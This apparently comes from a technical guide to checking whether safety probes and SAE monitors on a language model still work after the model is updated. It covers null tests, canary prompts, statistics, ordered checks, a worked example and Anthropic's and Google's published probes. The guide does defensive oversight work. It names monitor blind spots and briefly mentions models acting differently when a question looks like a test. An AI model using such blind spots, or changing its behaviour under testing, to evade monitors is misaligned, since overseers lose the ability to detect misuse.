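- **The set-up:** software versions, the type of graphics card and the result of the null test described below.

If the monitor reads one averaged vector per prompt, the activations for 5,000 prompts take up only about 41 megabytes, assuming 4,096 coordinates per vector at two bytes each.

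The configuration belongs on the list because releases often change it along with the weights. It changed in seven of the 18 pairs of public models that Shire and Kim examined. One of the seven was the Mistral chat update that halved the probe's detection rate. That update also changed how the model encodes token positions.

The owner should also write down what the monitor is supposed to do. Gao lists eight things that determine what a claim about a monitor means, including its target, when it reads the model, what counts as one case and how its owner set the threshold. Evidence gathered under one set of these choices does not automatically apply to another. For example, a 1% false-positive rate per message does not establish the rate per conversation.

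### Measuring the noise with a null test

In a null test, the owner reruns the old model on the canary set and compares the new scores with the stored ones. The model is the same, so any difference comes from noise or a software bug.

The two runs don't have to match exactly, and the tolerance should apply to their scores and alarms rather than their activations. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of graphics card and had decided in advance to treat the cards as equivalent only if no activation differed by more than 0.0001. The cards failed this test, and the activations were identical at just one of 17 layers, yet the probe's false-positive rate hardly changed.

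Replies vary more, because a model that samples its words writes a different reply each time. Kaplan had 40 versions of two models answer the same questions twice. On the questions about taking resources, each version's share of right answers typically differed by about three percentage points between the two rounds. Results for one unchanged model also varied by up to about three points between server instances, so both models should run on the same server.

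The owner also needs to know that the check can detect real damage. Kaplan tested this by fine-tuning models on known proportions of harmful advice. One simpler test is to add half a standard deviation to every stored score and confirm that the check raises a warning. Running the check on a past fine-tuned model known to break the monitor is a more realistic test.

### How many prompts are enough?

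If a probe flags 10 of 1,000 benign prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The table shows what happens if the rate then doubles.

| Benign prompts | Old model flags | 95% interval | New model flags | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.8% | 20 | 1.3–3.1% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.8–1.3% | 100 | 1.6–2.4% |

The doubling is clear with 5,000 prompts but not with 1,000, where the intervals overlap and a standard test that treats the two groups as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.07.

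Running the same prompts through both models makes the comparison sharper, because only the prompts whose result changes carry information about the update. Suppose that, of the 1,000 prompts, 11 are newly flagged and one is no longer flagged. If the update had no tendency to raise or lower scores, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would be

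2 × (1 + 12)/2¹² ≈ 0.006.

The counts are still 10 and 20, but the evidence for a change is now strong. Pairing does not reduce the uncertainty in the new rate, which could still be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%.

Kaplan also reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For paired alarms, the standard error is about √m/n, where m is the number of prompts whose result changes and n is the total number of prompts. With 12 changes in 1,000 prompts, the smallest detectable change is about 1 percentage point, just enough to detect an alarm rate doubling from 1% to 2%. With 60 changes in 5,000 prompts, it is about 0.4 points.

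A result of "no change" should come with a similar limit. If six of 5,000 prompts are newly flagged and five are no longer flagged, the flag rate has risen by 0.02 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about −0.09 to 0.13. The owner can then report that any rise is probably below 0.13 points, which is more useful than reporting only "no change".

Labelled positives are usually scarcer. If a probe catches 42 of 60 harmful prompts in a category, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 57% to 80%. Comparing results on the same prompts before and after the update helps here too. If ten prompts stop being caught and one starts, the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 1% when losses and gains are equally likely. But a small set is better for detecting a loss than for estimating its size. Shire and Kim's estimates, each based on 47 to 99 prompts, were within a factor of 1.5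 of the true loss in only five of nine cases.

These calculations assume the prompts are independent. Kaplan tested six paraphrases of each question and treated the six as one unit when calculating uncertainty, because a model tends to answer them alike. Similarly, five rewordings of one request for malware add much less information than five different requests.

Resetting a threshold with a statistical guarantee requires a minimum number of independent benign cases. Suppose the owner places the threshold at the highest of m benign scores. The chance that all m scores fall outside the top share α of benign scores is (1 − α)^m. For the true false-positive rate to stay below α with 95% confidence, this chance can be at most 0.05, so

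m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

Gao reports that a 5% limit requires 59 cases. A 1% limit requires 299. On a benchmark of web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms despite an AUC of 0.874.

### Deciding which monitors to test first

An owner with hundreds of monitors may not be able to test them all on the day of an update. Duan's predictor of AUC loss, which doesn't require running the updated model, can help the owner decide which to test first. Its inputs include the old probe's calibration error, the probe's detection rate at fixed false-positive rates, and whether the update trains the model on the property the probe detects.

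Duan compared the predictor with eight lookup tables. Each table uses the average past loss in similar cases as its prediction, such as cases with the same kind of update or the same update and property. For each comparison, Duan left one group of results out of the training data and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses in that group. A correlation of 1 means the predictor or table ranked the losses in the correct order, and 0 means its ranking had no relation to the actual one.

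| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One kind of update | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One monitored property | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One language model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

Duan decided in advance that the predictor should win by at least 0.05 in two of the four comparisons, and it did so in three. It fell short in the comparison across language models, where it had only one model to learn from. When the owner could test only 30% of the cases, testing in the predicted order found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than testing in the simpler orders.

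The lookup tables also do fairly well, and an owner without thousands of past results can apply their main lessons directly. These are to check fine-tuned models before quantised ones and, going by Duan's data, privacy probes before refusal probes.

The predictions can't replace the tests. In one comparison, they differed from the actual change in AUC by 0.024 on average, which is large compared with the median loss of 0.037 under LoRA. The predictor also forecasts only AUC, so it can't predict the threshold failures that Shire and Kim found in probes whose AUC barely changed.

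### The order of checks for a probe

The first four checks in the table should be run after every update. Duan recommends spot checks even after quantisation. The remaining steps are repairs, and each is needed only if the one before it fails.

| Step | What it needs | Result that calls for more work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare tokens, template and configuration | Stored files | The tokens differ: test the new model with both templates |
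| 2. Null test | The old model | The stored alarms don't recur: fix the software first |
| 3. Count alarms on benign prompts | One run of the new model | The rate doubles or halves: reset the threshold, but only after step 4 |
| 4. Measure detection in each category, and the ranking | Labelled prompts | A category loses 10 points, or AUC falls by 0.05: go to step 5 |
| 5. Reset the threshold | Stored benign prompts | Detection is still too low: go to step 6 |
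| 6. Realign, then reset the threshold | Old and new activations of the same prompts | Detection or false alarms are still off target: go to step 7 |
| 7. Refit the probe | Labelled training prompts | The refit also fails: try other layers, tokens or kinds of monitor |

The cut-offs come from Duan and from Shire and Kim, and an owner should adjust them to how much harm errors would do. If an alarm blocks a paying customer, a 50% rise in false alarms may already be too much. Step 3 should use the same false-positive rate as the deployed monitor, because the result can depend on it. Of the 11 comparisons that failed with Shire and Kim's 1% threshold, five passed with a 5% threshold. If the benign set is small, the estimated-rate check can supplement the count.

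For the ranking in step 4, Cunningham and colleagues used a version of AUC that suits monitors with few false alarms. It averages the detection rate over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They preferred it to the detection rate at a single false-positive rate, which they found too noisy.

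### The order of checks for an SAE

The order of checks for an SAE depends on how it is used. If an alarm relies on one latent, the owner should test that latent before measuring how well the SAE reconstructs activations overall.

| Step | What it needs | Result that calls for more work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare tokens and median activation norms | One run of the new model | The norms have shifted: recompute the scaling factor and test with both |
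| 2. Compare the tracked latents' alarms and values on stored passages | The SAE's encoder | Alarms have changed: reset the latent's threshold if its values still correlate with the old ones, otherwise go to step 6 |
| 3. Measure explained variance without extreme tokens and PC1 | The whole SAE | It falls by more than in the null test: go to step 4 |
| 4. Splice in the reconstruction, separately for each kind of text | Two more runs of the new model | The added loss is well above its value on the old model: go to step 6 |
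| 5. Test whether the old labels still predict the latents' values | A language model as judge | A label's score falls clearly: write a new label or drop the latent |
| 6. Train the SAE further, or train a new one | Millions of tokens or more | Reconstruction recovers: refit every probe and threshold that uses the latents |

Step 5 applies to every tracked latent, even if the SAE passes steps 3 and 4, because good reconstruction doesn't show that a label is still right.

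These checks can disagree. Suppose explained variance on instructions falls from 76% to 55%, but the tracked latent still fires on 48 of 50 stored passages and on none of the near misses. The owner can keep the alarm, but the SAE now misses much of what the model represents, so the owner should stop using it to look for unexpected behaviour. If explained variance stays at 76% but the latent fires on only 20 of the 50 passages, the alarm has failed.

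### One update from start to finish

In this invented example, a company uses a probe to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud and chemical weapons. The threshold flags 1% of ordinary prompts. The company fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations and then runs its canary set, which has 5,000 ordinary prompts and 80 harmful ones in each category.

The tokens are the same for both models, and in the null test the result changes for only two of the 5,000 benign prompts. The first measurements on the new model are reassuring. CKA is 0.99, and the median norm has risen by 2%. The probe's AUC has fallen from 0.983 to 0.963, well within Duan's limit.

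The probe now flags 150 ordinary prompts, up from 50. It flags 104 that it didn't flag before and no longer flags four that it did. It catches 181 harmful prompts in total, compared with 180 before, but it catches more in some categories and fewer in others.

| Harmful prompts caught, out of 80 | Old model | New model, old threshold | New model, new threshold | New model, refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
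| Cyberattacks | 60 | 68 | 58 | 61 |
| Fraud | 58 | 66 | 55 | 59 |
| Chemical weapons | 62 | 47 | 33 | 61 |
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 1% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Most prompts now score higher, which explains both the false alarms and the better detection of cyberattacks and fraud, but chemical-weapons prompts now score lower. In that category, the monitor misses 17 prompts it used to catch and catches two it used to miss, a split that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. CKA could not show this because it compares whole activations, and the overall AUC averages this category with two that the update did not harm. For chemical-weapons prompts alone, AUC has fallen from 0.985 to 0.931, which does exceed Duan's limit.

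If the company had tested only benign prompts, it would have reset the threshold and stopped there. The reset restores the false-positive rate to 1%, but it lowers detection of chemical-weapons requests from 47 to 33. Realignment followed by another reset raises detection to 45, still far below the original 62. A refit probe catches 61, so the signal is still present in the new model.

The probe needs retraining. The company has now compared several repairs on the same 240 harmful prompts, which makes the best one look slightly better than it is, so it confirms the refit probe's performance on labelled prompts it has not used before. Until the new probe is ready, the old threshold is the better of two poor choices if an alarm only sends a request to a second classifier. Meanwhile, the company also sends chemistry questions straight to that classifier. If detection had remained adequate in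 all three categories after the reset, a new threshold would have been enough.

### What the canary set cannot catch

Canary prompts test only the behaviours they were written for. An update may teach the model to use a new tool or language, or a concept for which the old SAE has no latent, and the results on the stored prompts will still look normal. The owner should therefore read the description of each update and write prompts for whatever it adds. These new prompts have no earlier results to compare with, so the owner has to set a minimum detection rate for them.

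Every check on benign prompts can miss a shift confined to one category, as in the example. Labelled prompts can reveal it, but Shire and Kim stress that these prompts protect only the categories they cover, and only while the prompts stay secret.

Another problem with replies is that a model may behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan had two language models rate how test-like each question was, and the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others. This is reassuring for the two small models studied, but Kaplan does not rule out an effect.

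Stored prompts may also differ from current traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two text-based systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic. Running the same prompts before and after an update still shows how the model change affects the monitor, but the monitor's flag rate on current traffic can be quite different from its rate on those prompts.

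### What Google and Anthropic say about their deployed probes

Both companies have described probes they developed for products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. The paper tests many changes in the inputs, including longer prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, but its main text does not describe how Google checks a probe when the model changes.

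Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects, and that Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in a month-long "shadow deployment" starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

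This design can tolerate more false alarms from the probe, because a false alarm leads to a second look before any refusal. It doesn't protect against a fall in the probe's scores, since harmful exchanges below the threshold never reach the second classifier. The probe also affects the final decision, which uses the score

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

If an update added 1 to every probe score, the final score of every exchange the probe passes to the second classifier would rise by 0.55, even if that classifier's score stayed the same. The owner of such a system therefore has to recheck both thresholds.

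The second classifier can help with that check because it reads text rather than the protected model's activations. After an update, the owner could run it on a random sample of the exchanges the probe let through and count how many it classifies as harmful. Harmful exchanges are rare, so the sample would need to be large, and this method would reveal only misses that the second classifier can detect.

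The update experiments may not predict how Anthropic's probe would perform after a model update. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the best probe combined activations from all layers, while Duan, Shire and Kim, and Tsatsos tested probes that read one layer at a time. An update could affect an all-layer probe less, because a change at one layer alters only part of its input, or more, because the probe also reads the layers that change most.

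Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the main text of the paper describes how the company revalidates the probe after a model change. The paper reports probes on both Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't say whether Anthropic trained the second one from scratch. The companies may well run such checks without describing them, but their accounts don't show whether they refit their probes for each release, test the old ones first, or do both.
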